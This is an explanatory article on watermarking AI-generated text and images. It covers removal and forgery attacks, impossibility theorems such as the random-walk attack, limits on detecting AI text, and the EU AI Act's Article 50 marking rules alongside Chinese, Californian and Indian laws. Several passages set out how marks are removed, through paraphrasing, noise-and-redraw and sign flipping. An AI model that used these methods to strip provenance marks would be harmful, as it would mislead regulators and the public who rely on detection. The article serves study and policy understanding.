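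They also tried to teach a neural network to recognise each mark from 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. For the other schemes they tested, the network was always right on new pictures. For their own scheme, it memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. An attack like Quiring and Rieck's on Broken Arrows can't begin if a network can't learn to recognise the mark.

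Ordinary damage had little effect on detection. JPEG compression at quality 20, which blurred the pictures noticeably, lowered the detection rate from 100 to 94 per cent, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The mark could also carry a 512-bit message that survived various attacks, or about 2,500 bits if nobody altered the picture.

However, Gunn and colleagues used groups of three in most of these tests, which does not guarantee secrecy. A brute-force search for one of the secret groups takes about 16,384² steps, or 270 million, which an ordinary computer can manage. For secrecy, they recommend groups of seven, which raises the number of steps to about 2 × 10²⁵. Their detector still works at that setting on untouched pictures, but they chose three because it is more robust. The experiments therefore don't show that one mark can have both the full cryptographic guarantee and the measured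 robustness. Gunn and colleagues warn against using their scheme for steganography, where discovery could be disastrous. A provider that mainly wants to preserve quality can accept the weaker setting more easily.

They suggest giving the key only to large distributors of content, such as Meta and X, which could then filter AI pictures without exposing what users do privately. With a public detector, that secrecy is lost, because anyone can submit a picture and learn whether it carries the mark. Still, Christ and colleagues point out that even publishing the key doesn't harm quality for any use unrelated to the key.

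### Removing and forging a mark nobody can see

An attacker can damage a mark without detecting it, because users of AI services can assume that the output is marked and alter it. Christ and colleagues describe a way to get unmarked text from any undetectable scheme by requesting one token at a time, although at 2023 prices an 8,000-token answer would have cost about $960 instead of 48 cents.

*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) presents both an attack on image marks in the starting noise and a defence. Such marks can be vulnerable because someone who recovers the noise can see which numbers lie near zero, where a tiny change reverses the sign. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 1, reversing the 40 per cent nearest to zero takes a typical change of 0.19 per number. Random noise would have to be about 16 times as strong to reverse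 as many. With 40 per cent of the signs reversed, a detector that read only the signs would find 50.4 per cent of its groups of three intact, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Gunn and colleagues' detector reduces this danger by giving less weight to numbers near zero. A provider could also apply a secret rotation to the noise before reading the signs, much as Gesny and Giboulot do with their messages. The rotated noise has the same distribution, so the mark stays undetectable, but outsiders can't tell which numbers are close to changing sign. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, the 2026 design that makes a detector's answers uninformative, also builds on pseudorandom codes.

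Forgers can copy an undetectable mark without recognising it. Gunn and colleagues found that their mark resisted a forgery attack guided by a trained network, because the network couldn't learn the mark. But *Reject and Report* (Asokan, 2026) describes an attacker who needs only one marked picture and a substitute model to put the mark on any other picture, including a genuine photograph.

Asokan's remedy, Tripwire-WM, uses the part of the noise that Gunn and colleagues left random. The signs of the noise values still carry the code, while their sizes record what the picture shows, without changing the overall distribution of those sizes. If someone moves the mark to a picture of something else, the detector finds a valid mark with the wrong description, rejects the picture, and reports a forgery. Asokan proves that adding the description keeps the underlying mark undetectable. As with SEAL's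 captions, the description may miss a small edit that matters.

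## Is there a proof that every watermark can be removed?

No proof covers every watermark, but one from 2023 comes close. It shows that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can judge whether content is good enough and can keep making small changes until the result no longer depends on the marked original. How well real attackers meet those conditions differs between text, images and audio. Other proofs guarantee that certain marks survive a limited number of edits. They don't contradict the 2023 proof because they assume different limits on the attacker.

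### A game with limits on both sides

In 2003 Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan published a theory of watermarking in which the attacker does not always win. They treated watermarking as a game between an embedder and an attacker who knows the method but not the key. The embedder may change the content by a limited amount, and the attacker may then change the marked content by another limited amount. Moulin and O'Sullivan worked out how much information the mark can reliably carry when both sides play as well as possible.

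For content whose values follow a bell curve, and for changes that are small compared with the content, the capacity is roughly

bits per value = ½ × log₂(1 + D₁ / D₂)

where D₁ is the largest mean squared change the embedder may make and D₂ is the attacker's limit. In the earlier example of 10,000 values, the embedder adds or subtracts 1, so D₁ is 1. An attacker with the same limit leaves room for about 5,000 bits. An attacker who may make changes twice as large, which raises D₂ to 4, leaves room for about 1,600. The capacity reaches zero only when the attacker may change the content so much that they could replace it with a blank.

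This hopeful result depends on measuring the attack by mean squared difference, which has the same faults as PSNR and can't sensibly compare a reworded paragraph with the original. Attackers want a result they can use, even if it differs greatly from the original. The 2023 proof therefore requires the attacker to preserve quality rather than stay within a set distance of the original.

### The random walk

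Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, start from the observation that someone with a marked essay doesn't need a rewording of that essay. Another essay that would get the same grade is just as useful. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The attacker can tell whether a changed response is at least as good an answer to the prompt as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, such as replacing a few words, that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality.
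3. Chains of such changes connect all the good responses, so a long enough chain can lead from any of them to any other.
4. The detector rarely flags unmarked content.

The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. This is a random walk through the good responses. As with shuffling cards, after enough steps the result no longer depends on the starting point. The attacker's tools don't depend on the key, so by then the response doesn't either, and the detector flags it only as often as it flags any unmarked response.

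In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − false alarm rate)/2, or 45 per cent if the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. The probability is halved because this version covers only marked responses of at least median quality. If the third premise also holds for poorer responses, the probability approaches 1 minus the false alarm rate. The number of changes the attack needs grows in proportion to the number of steps before the walk's position barely depends on where it started, and the theorem doesn't give that number of steps for real essays or pictures.

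Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news stories written by Llama-2-7B, an open model, with three text marks. A smaller model replaced short stretches of text. A program trained to predict human preferences, with some help from GPT-3.5, rejected changes that made a story worse. The green-list mark's average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text to 1.6. The scores for the other two marks fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 compared the stories before and after the attack, on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the attacked version). The average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight loss of quality.

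The smaller model could not have written stories this good alone. When the researchers had it write the stories itself, GPT-4 rated Llama's version much better in all 40 cases. With a good judge to check its edits, the smaller model had therefore preserved the quality of a stronger model's writing.

The scores also show that the walks ended too early to remove every trace of the original text. After a long enough walk, scores would average 0, as they do for unmarked text. The attacked green-list stories averaged 1.6, so roughly half would probably still set off a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, though few would at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues expect longer walks to lower the scores further.

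For pictures, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly repainted a random square, 0.02 times the picture's size, until a judging program had accepted 100 changes. If each square covered 2 per cent of the area, about 13 per cent of the picture would remain untouched. Before the attack, the marked pictures matched the watermark so closely that an unmarked picture would do as well less than once in 50,000 times on average. After the attack, an unmarked picture would do as well 6 per cent of the time for one scheme and 21 per cent for the other. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was only a little weaker than the models that had made the pictures.

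### How well the premises hold

For an ordinary essay, the first premise is easy to meet, because judging a text is usually no harder than writing one. But the judge has to measure what the attacker cares about, and the walk isn't designed to preserve meaning. In one published example, an essay about whether beginners contribute more than experts ended up attributing the claim that "the beginner is king" to its prompt. Such changes may not matter to a spammer, but someone who wants to pass off an accurate report as their own needs a judge that also checks the facts.

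Computer code is even harder to alter safely, since a small change can stop a program from working. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that an attacker would have to check whether each altered program still does exactly what the prompt asked, which is an open problem and takes a lot of computing. Coding models have improved greatly since then and can write and run tests for their own changes, so this objection is now weaker. The paper itself attacks code watermarks by obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does and needs no random walk.

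The third premise is harder to check. If a prompt has only one right answer, the walk can't move, but there is also no choice in which to hide a mark. An essay prompt with good answers on both sides is a more difficult case. An essay halfway between the sides contradicts itself, so a walk that rejects every drop in quality may never cross from one to the other. That could protect a mark in the choice of argument, which small edits can't undo, but not a mark in the choice of words, because each side has plenty of unmarked essays.

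With pictures, the amount of computing required has been an obstacle. Gesny and Giboulot found the original attack slow and inefficient. The autoencoder attack in their 2026 comparison, a simplified version, removed marks far better with a fraction of the computing. But it replaced the judge of quality with PSNR, and PSNR limits the attacker by distance, as in Moulin and O'Sullivan's game. The results are therefore weak evidence about the 2023 theorem's first premise.

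The premises have the least support for audio. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method applies to any medium, but neither they nor Gesny and Giboulot tested it on audio. An attacker would need one program that can replace short stretches of speech without changing the voice or leaving an audible join, and another that can detect when the first has failed.

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers more than defenders. They imagine asking a very capable model for an essay that also meets a mathematical condition, chosen so that only about one of all the good essays meets it. The model would then have no choice between essays, and so no way to hide a mark. In 2023 models could not evaluate even simple conditions like this. A model that can run code now can, but finding an essay that meets the condition is harder than checking one. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good essays, no computer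 can find the right one by trial, so the condition would have to be simple enough to work backwards from it to the essay.

### Telling AI text from human text

A different theorem concerns detectors that try to distinguish AI writing from human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, used earlier to test SEAL, is here the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and human writers produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

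The bound follows from the definition of TV. The share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1 per cent of human texts can catch at most 21 per cent of AI texts. Averaging this limit over all false alarm rates gives an AUROC of at most 0.68. A detector can catch 90 per cent of AI texts with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent only if TV is at least 0.89.

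Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve. In their estimates, it fell with each larger version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This grouping can hide differences between two writers but not create them, so the true distances may have been much larger.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that TV can be small for one sentence but becomes large over many. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60 per cent of AI sentences and 40 per cent of human ones, and nothing else differs. TV is then 0.2 for one sentence, 0.69 for 25 independent sentences and 0.96 for 100, which raises the limit on AUROC to more than 0.99. In general, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for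 a single sample, so halving TV requires about four times as many.

In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages by the same kind of writer instead of one raised its AUROC from 73 to 97 per cent. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise it to only about 81 per cent, so some of the gain probably came from how the researchers built the pairs or trained the classifier.

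Sadasivan and colleagues answer that sentences in one document are not independent, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for several versions of an essay. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent sentences, but these require more samples. Their argument is therefore stronger for an account that has posted hundreds of times than for one short text.

The bound does little to limit detection of a keyed watermark, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. For someone with the key, marked text differs sharply from human text, even though it looks ordinary to everyone else. In the earlier green-list example, the two lay 5.7 standard deviations apart, so TV is almost 1 and the bound allows nearly perfect detection.

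Sadasivan and colleagues also consider the objection that all models pick words with pseudorandom numbers, which come from a starting value called a seed. Given the seed, a model's output is almost fixed, so it is easy to tell from human writing. They reply that no efficient detector can use this without knowing the seed, and that an evader can change the seed. The second point holds for people who run their own model, but customers of a commercial service can't change the provider's key, which the provider's detector has.

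The bound also applies to reworded text. If a paraphrasing program writes as a person expressing the same idea would, no detector can catch its output without also flagging text written by people. Real paraphrasers often keep phrases from the marked text, and those phrases retain part of the mark. Repeated rewording removes more of them. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, it cut detection of a green-list mark from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent, although raters scored only 70 per cent of the reworded passages highly for preserving the content.

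### Removal by adding noise and redrawing

One proof for images requires neither a judge of quality nor a random walk. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies redrawing attacks like those in the 2024 removal contest. The attacker adds random noise to the picture, or to a list of numbers that represents it, and a program then reconstructs the picture.

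The noise does the removing. Suppose a detector even knew exactly what the marked and unmarked versions looked like beforehand. It would still have to decide which of the two lay under the noise. That is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart, where

d = L × Δ / σ

Δ is the size of the mark, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. σ is the strength of the noise on each number, and L measures how much the conversion to numbers enlarges or shrinks the mark. If the noise is added directly to the pixels, L is 1. The reconstruction can't restore the mark, because the program receives only the noisy version. When *d* is 1, no detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent can find more than 9 per cent of marked pictures.

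The guarantee can require a lot of noise, because Δ adds up the changes to every value. In the example of 10,000 values, a pattern of ±1 has a total size of 100. Bringing *d* down to 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of 100, on content whose standard deviation is 10, which would leave a program little to reconstruct. An attacker can use less noise if the conversion discards most of the mark, which makes L small. Real detectors also have much less information than the one in the proof. Zhao and colleagues removed 98 per cent of the marks made by RivaGAN, a resilient scheme, while keeping PSNR above 30 decibels, so the attack works in practice at noise levels where the proof may guarantee little.

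Marks that change a picture's layout or meaning fall outside the proof because their Δ is enormous. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise, so the model draws a different picture of the same subject. Noise strong enough to hide the difference between the two pictures would also obscure their subject. Tree-Ring resisted Zhao and colleagues' attacks, but no theorem guarantees that it resists others, and UnMarker later weakened marks of this kind considerably. Zhao and colleagues also call such a mark somewhat "visible" because it changes the picture. That matters little to a user who never sees the unmarked version, but it means a finished photograph can't be marked this way.

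### Marks with a guaranteed tolerance

Some schemes have proofs that their marks survive any attack up to a certain size. Unigram, one of the text marks that Zhang and colleagues attacked, uses a single secret green list for the whole text instead of a new one after each word, so replacing a token lowers the green count by at most one. Suppose a 200-token text has 140 green tokens and the detector reports a mark at 117 or more, which gives a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent if the tokens are independent. The mark then survives any 23 replacements, even by someone who has the list. If each word's list depended on the word before it, one replacement could lower the count by two, and the mark would be guaranteed to survive only 11.

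Attackers need less text to learn a fixed list, and a common word that happens to be green raises the count every time it appears, which makes false alarms harder to control. Zhang and colleagues' random walk also defeated Unigram. This does not contradict Unigram's proof, because the walk can make any number of replacements.

The codes behind undetectable marks can tolerate much more. Christ and Gunn's can survive random changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half, and *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no scheme can do better. If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin toss, half of the bits change on average, and the result is a random string with no connection to the key. A detector with few false alarms must classify that string as unmarked, so it cannot detect a mark after this much damage.

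With a long enough string, a simple design can survive an attacker who flips any fraction of the bits below one half. The key is a random string that the embedder also uses as the mark, and the detector counts the bits that differ from it. With 16,384 bits, an unrelated string has about 8,192 mismatches, with a standard deviation of 64. If an attacker flips 45 per cent of the mark's bits at random, it has about 7,373 mismatches, which is 12.8 standard deviations lower. This design is not undetectable, because it reuses one string, but it shows that the limit of one half is exact.

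Francati and colleagues then tested how close ordinary editing comes to the limit, using Gunn and colleagues' image mark, which stores its code in the signs of the starting noise. Blur, added noise and colour changes flipped at most 26 per cent of the signs, even when they visibly damaged the picture. Cropping a narrow border and enlarging the rest to the original size flipped about 48 per cent. The decoder never recovered the mark in more than a thousand trials of this crop, and the pictures looked almost unchanged.

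Most of the signs survived the crop, though. When the researchers filled the missing border with black instead of enlarging the picture, so that everything stayed in place, only about 17 per cent flipped. The enlarged version had mainly lost its alignment, the weakness that StirMark exposed in 1997. A detector that tried many possible crops might recover the mark, but it would need more computing and have more chances of a false alarm.

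### What the theorems leave possible

Together, these results rule out a mark that survives every attacker who can judge quality well, has enough time, and doesn't need to keep the original wording or detail. They still allow marks that survive a stated amount of editing, and marks that can't be removed without damaging the content or leaving evidence of the attack.

One realistic aim is to ensure that studying a watermark gives an attacker little advantage. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* compares an attacker who has studied many items marked with the same key with one who blindly adds random noise, and defines a mark as resistant to removal if the informed attacker does almost no better. Enough noise always removes such a mark, so the definition is consistent with the impossibility theorems. The paper also tests an attack that changes a picture's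 starting noise less, but the altered noise no longer looks like ordinary random noise, and the resulting pictures were visibly worse.

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) look for similar traces in finished pictures. Ateniese also co-wrote *Watermarks in the Sand*. The two argue that an attacker who wants a fake to pass as an ordinary photograph has failed if the removal is recognisable. They trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, including the random walk, Zhao and colleagues' regeneration and UnMarker. With a target false alarm rate of 1 per cent, each detector recognised at least 99 per cent of its method's output. In a stricter test of 750 pictures from five methods, only one lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped detection.

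An attacker can adapt to a particular detector. When the researchers adjusted one removal method's output to fool their detector, the detector missed 99.97 per cent of the pictures, but a newly trained detector then separated them from clean pictures perfectly. No theorem shows that removal must leave such traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that a remover would leave none if it kept a picture's content and redrew the remaining detail exactly as an unmarked source would have produced it. Current programs do not redraw detail that well, but better generative models may.

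For now, this defence requires examples of each remover's output, and the researchers do not claim that their detectors would recognise a new remover's output. They trained the detectors partly on genuine photographs that had been run through the removers. A trace is therefore evidence that someone used a remover, whether or not an AI model made the picture.

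## What do the new marking laws require, and can watermarks meet them?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their output about as well as current technology allows. It does not require a watermark that survives every capable attacker, which the theorems rule out. Watermarks can meet most of the law's requirements when people share pictures carelessly. They are much less effective against a student who uses a rewording program, and have very little effect against someone who makes a fake with an unmarked model.

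### Who has to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. Their providers must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this requirement. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

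A provider is any person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, whether free or paid. Providers based outside the EU have the same duty. A company that retrains another firm's system and releases the result under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system. A provider that marks its output but offers no way to find the marks does not comply.

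The people who use these systems have different duties. A business that publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial. It must also disclose AI text on matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals have no such duty. The Commission's examples include students who use AI to write their homework and people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Platforms that only carry other people's content are also outside Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. Many of those who handle marked content therefore have no duty under Article 50 to keep the mark.

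The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Those systems could lawfully produce unmarked content until then, and nobody has to retroactively mark output from before August. A lot of unmarked AI content will therefore stay in circulation.

A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. National authorities enforce the rule, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Poland's office, the first national AI enforcement body to be fully set up, began work on 28 October, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from the technology desk of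 the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). The report also says the EU is still drafting common technical standards for marks and detectors, so companies began complying without them.

### What the law leaves unmarked

Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or changes that leave the substance of the user's material intact. These exemptions cover correcting grammar, sharpening a photograph, blurring a face and colouring a black-and-white film. Providers must still mark the output when a system summarises a text, replaces a face, or removes a person in a way that changes what a picture means. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt.

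The European Commission also counts AI translation as a minor alteration, which the law does not require to be marked. Anthropic's watermark goes further, so the press offices that Axios warned about may find a mark in a translated statement.

The rule does not cover source code or its comments. That exemption fits Nemecek and colleagues' finding that a mark in code is barely detectable. The rule also does not cover single words, image captions or messages sent only between machines. Some internal technical documents in industry are exempt too, if the company has safeguards to keep them from outsiders.

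Someone can use a trivial AI edit to put a real AI mark on a genuine picture. The editing exemption could protect some honest photographers from this, because a service that only brightens a picture has no duty to mark it. But the exemption still allows the mark, and a provider that marks everything doesn't have to judge whether each edit changed the picture's meaning.

### Four demands and an escape clause

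The Act requires marks and detectors to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". In the Commission's interpretation, the words mean the following:

- *Effective*: the provider can detect its own marks, and people can use the result to distinguish its AI content from other content.
- *Reliable*: the detector is accurate on content that nobody has altered, across everything the system produces.
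- *Robust*: the detector stays accurate after common alterations and after deliberate attacks.
- *Interoperable*: people can detect AI content across different providers' systems, whichever marking techniques those providers use.

The Commission uses "robust" to cover both what researchers call robustness and what they call security. Read literally, the requirement would oblige a provider's marks to withstand removal attacks that the strongest known schemes fail to stop.

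The Act requires providers to meet all four demands only as far as is technically feasible, considering the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission explains that providers need not use techniques that are still undeveloped or experimental. SAMark, which resists rewording but takes a lot of computing, would be hard to require under that test. However, feasibility doesn't depend on one firm's skills or resources, and providers have to keep improving their marks as accepted practice improves, so a watermark that was good enough in August 2026 may not be two years later.

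### Two layers for files, one for plain text

The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata and logging among the possible techniques, but leaves the choice to providers. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June, is more specific. Six independent experts wrote it after consulting more than 187 participants. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough.

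Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single technique yet meets all four demands for most content that people can share online. Signatories therefore put two layers of marking in pictures, audio, video and text files such as PDFs:

1. Digitally signed metadata records that AI generated or altered the content, with the time where the system knows it.
2. An imperceptible watermark stays in the content itself when someone strips the metadata.

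The layers fail in different ways. A signature is extremely hard to forge, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark survives the screenshot, but a capable attacker may be able to copy it. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produced, but these aren't sufficient by themselves. A product such as a car's navigation system may use metadata alone if its output cannot leave the device.

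Plain text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, needs no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 because current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall. In Google's tests, SynthID-Text detected most 400-token answers but missed most 50-token ones, so the threshold is in the range where detection improves with length but still misses many texts.

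Many product reviews, social media posts and short emails fall below the length threshold. A spammer loses nothing by keeping each message short, but a provider that uses a word-by-word marking method like Google's will usually mark short messages anyway.

### Detectors for the public, with an exception for text

Signatories must offer a free detector as a public specification, a program or an online service. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups get free access with no limit on volume. The detector's output must include a clear explanation of the result and indicate whether the detector found metadata or a watermark. On request, it must also include a signed record of the test.

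The general public must be able to test any content it may see. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for plain text, because a weak detector may mislead people. A signatory may restrict its text detector to verified experts until the technology improves. Anthropic has started with this restriction.

The Code's privacy and security rules are in tension. A provider must delete each submitted file immediately after testing it, though it may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. But to detect an attacker slowly searching for the detector's threshold, the provider needs some record of earlier files. The Code also encourages rate limits on queries, but the groups with unlimited access include small organisations whose accounts an attacker might borrow or steal.

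The Commission's riskier long-term aim is to have standard detectors that work for every provider and run on a person's own device. Such detectors do no harm for signed metadata, but they would expose today's neural watermarks to the full-knowledge attack that Gesny and Giboulot found so effective. The Commission says these detectors must be secure, but Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found no components good enough to build an image watermark that is both publicly checkable and robust.

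Signatories currently have until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors. They can adopt a common way of sending queries, join a shared detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that indicates which detector to use, or use a comparable method. An earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final Code softened this requirement. This was sensible because a signpost that everyone can read is also easy to find and attack.

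Without a signpost, a checker may have to run every provider's detector, and the false alarms add up. Suppose 50 independent detectors each have a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of them flags a given human-made picture is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

or nearly 5 per cent. At one in a million each, it is 0.005 per cent. A false alarm rate that looks acceptable for one company's website may be much too high for a service that combines them all.

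### A test with no pass mark

Bontcheva and colleagues list many changes that marks should survive. For pictures and sound, these include compression, cropping, rotation, pitch changes, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. For text, they include swapped words, look-alike letters from other alphabets, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. A mark should also survive if somebody blurs a few faces in a picture before submitting it.

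The Code then requires signatories to assess deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification. Signatories choose which attacks are plausible for their content, and they don't have to use independent testers. They also measure whether their detectors catch tampering with a mark that is meant to misrepresent where the content came from.

There is no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks by its own methods and industry practice. One provider could report that it finds 95 per cent of its texts with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and another that it finds 80 per cent with a false alarm rate of one in a million. The first detector finds a larger share of marked texts, but it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human-written texts, while the second would flag about one.

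The music industry made the opposite choice in 1997, when the IFPI set requirements for audio watermarks, some with exact figures. Petitcolas and colleagues thought no system could meet them all at once. Bontcheva and colleagues avoided that mistake, but a regulator will find it hard to tell when a signatory has failed. The Commission's AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories are to share methods in a task force.

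### Who signed

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 organisations that had signed the section for providers. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list did not include Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

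The list of signatories is a better guide to which companies have accepted common rules than to which ones mark their output, because a company that has not signed the Code may still mark its output. Apple, for example, is due to join the companies whose marks Google's public site can find. Non-signatories remain bound by Article 50 if they offer their systems in the EU. The Commission expects them to compare their methods with the Code's and to answer more questions from regulators.

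### China, California and India

Other governments have chosen different combinations of hidden marks and visible labels:

| Place | Start date | Hidden mark | Visible label | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Required from providers | Required from professional users for deepfakes and some public-interest text | Covered |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Required for many kinds of content | Covered |
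| California | 2 August 2026 | Required from large providers | Providers must offer the option | Not covered |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Metadata or another provenance mark, where feasible | Required | Not covered |

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content also require platforms that distribute content to look for the hidden label in a file's metadata and tell viewers what they find. If the label is missing but platforms detect other signs of AI, they must mark the item as suspected AI content. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Article 50 contains no such ban, although the Code bars signatories from offering or advertising removal tools.

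California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider and the system and is extremely difficult to remove, as far as that is feasible. The feasibility limit is an escape clause much like the EU's. An amendment in October 2025 moved the Act's start from January to August 2026. It also requires large platforms to show provenance information from 2027 and gives camera makers duties from 2028.

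Under India's rules for online intermediaries, a service that lets people create realistic synthetic pictures, video or audio must label them and may not let users remove the label or the hidden data. Large social networks must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

Cinavia showed that a mark has no effect where nothing checks for it, and the duties on platforms address that weakness. An EU provider can comply fully with Article 50 even if most people who see its pictures never check them for a mark. Europe's largest platforms do have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation, and the European Commission notes that marks can help them do so.

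### How companies have responded

In August 2026, Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text. It applies the mark worldwide, not only to European customers. A single policy is simpler, because text crosses borders and a provider based elsewhere can be liable when people use its output in the EU. But it also means that users in countries with no marking law receive marked text. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected claims that the mark makes AI writing worse.

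SynthID is becoming a common system for marking pictures and sound, and OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao have adopted it. Sharing one family of marks helps with interoperability, since one website can check several companies' output, and using fewer detectors reduces the total number of false alarms. But a removal method that works on one company's SynthID pictures would probably work on the others', and a leaked detector could affect them all.

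Google has made the visible label on its AI pictures optional while keeping the hidden mark. This fits Article 50, which requires only a machine-readable mark from providers and leaves visible labels to professional users. The Code makes it optional for providers to offer a button that adds a visible label. People who see an unlabelled picture learn nothing from the hidden mark unless they or the platform runs a detector.

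### Models that anyone can download

All these rules work best when the provider runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it. A separate program usually adds the mark, so people who run the model themselves can leave that program out.

The law has a matching gap, because Article 50 covers complete AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but not bare models. The European Commission only encourages developers of bare models to build in marking. Suppose a laboratory publishes only a model's weights, and a private person runs them with home-made software to produce a fake photograph. The laboratory did not provide a system, and the person, who made the photograph for personal, non-professional use, has no duty to label it. The photograph carries no mark, and on the Commission's reading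 it is hard to say who broke Article 50. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, may still apply.

A company that builds a public app on the same weights becomes a provider and must mark what the app produces. The gap is therefore widest for people who avoid public services, who are also the people fraud investigators most want to catch.

While the experts were drafting the Code, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, proposed a way to close this gap. Model developers would build in the mark during training, people who adapt models would preserve it where feasible, and websites that host models would make sure that each one had it. The final Code makes marking by model developers voluntary and gives hosting sites no such duty. California's law goes further. From 2027, it forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering systems that don't add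 the required disclosures.

A mark trained into the weights would be harder to switch off than a separate program, but someone with the weights can keep training the model until the mark fades. Older, unmarked models would also remain available, and people can use them to weaken the marks on other companies' text, as Zhang and colleagues did with a small model in their random-walk attack.

### Careless sharers, casual cheats and determined deceivers

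When someone carelessly posts a screenshot of an AI picture, the signed metadata disappears, but the watermark usually survives. Google's published figures for SynthID show very few misses after single alterations such as cropping, so the law's demands are realistic for pictures shared this way. Longer text also keeps its watermark when copied and pasted. Audio watermarks survive a lot of ordinary handling too, although companies have published fewer figures for them.

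A casual cheat will spend a few minutes and use free tools. Bontcheva and colleagues class paraphrasing and back-translation as typical processing, alongside screenshots, so they expect a text mark to survive this person's edits. Huo and colleagues' tests of SynthID-Text showed that it often doesn't. A provider that relies on such a mark still complies, because the law requires only what is feasible. Many cheats won't reword anything, and a teacher with access to the detector can still catch them if the text is long enough.

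Someone determined to deceive people has more options. The Code requires signatories to assess removal attacks, but not to defeat any particular share of them. Tools such as UnMarker weaken even resistant image marks without access to a detector. A deceiver can also use a downloadable model that adds no mark.

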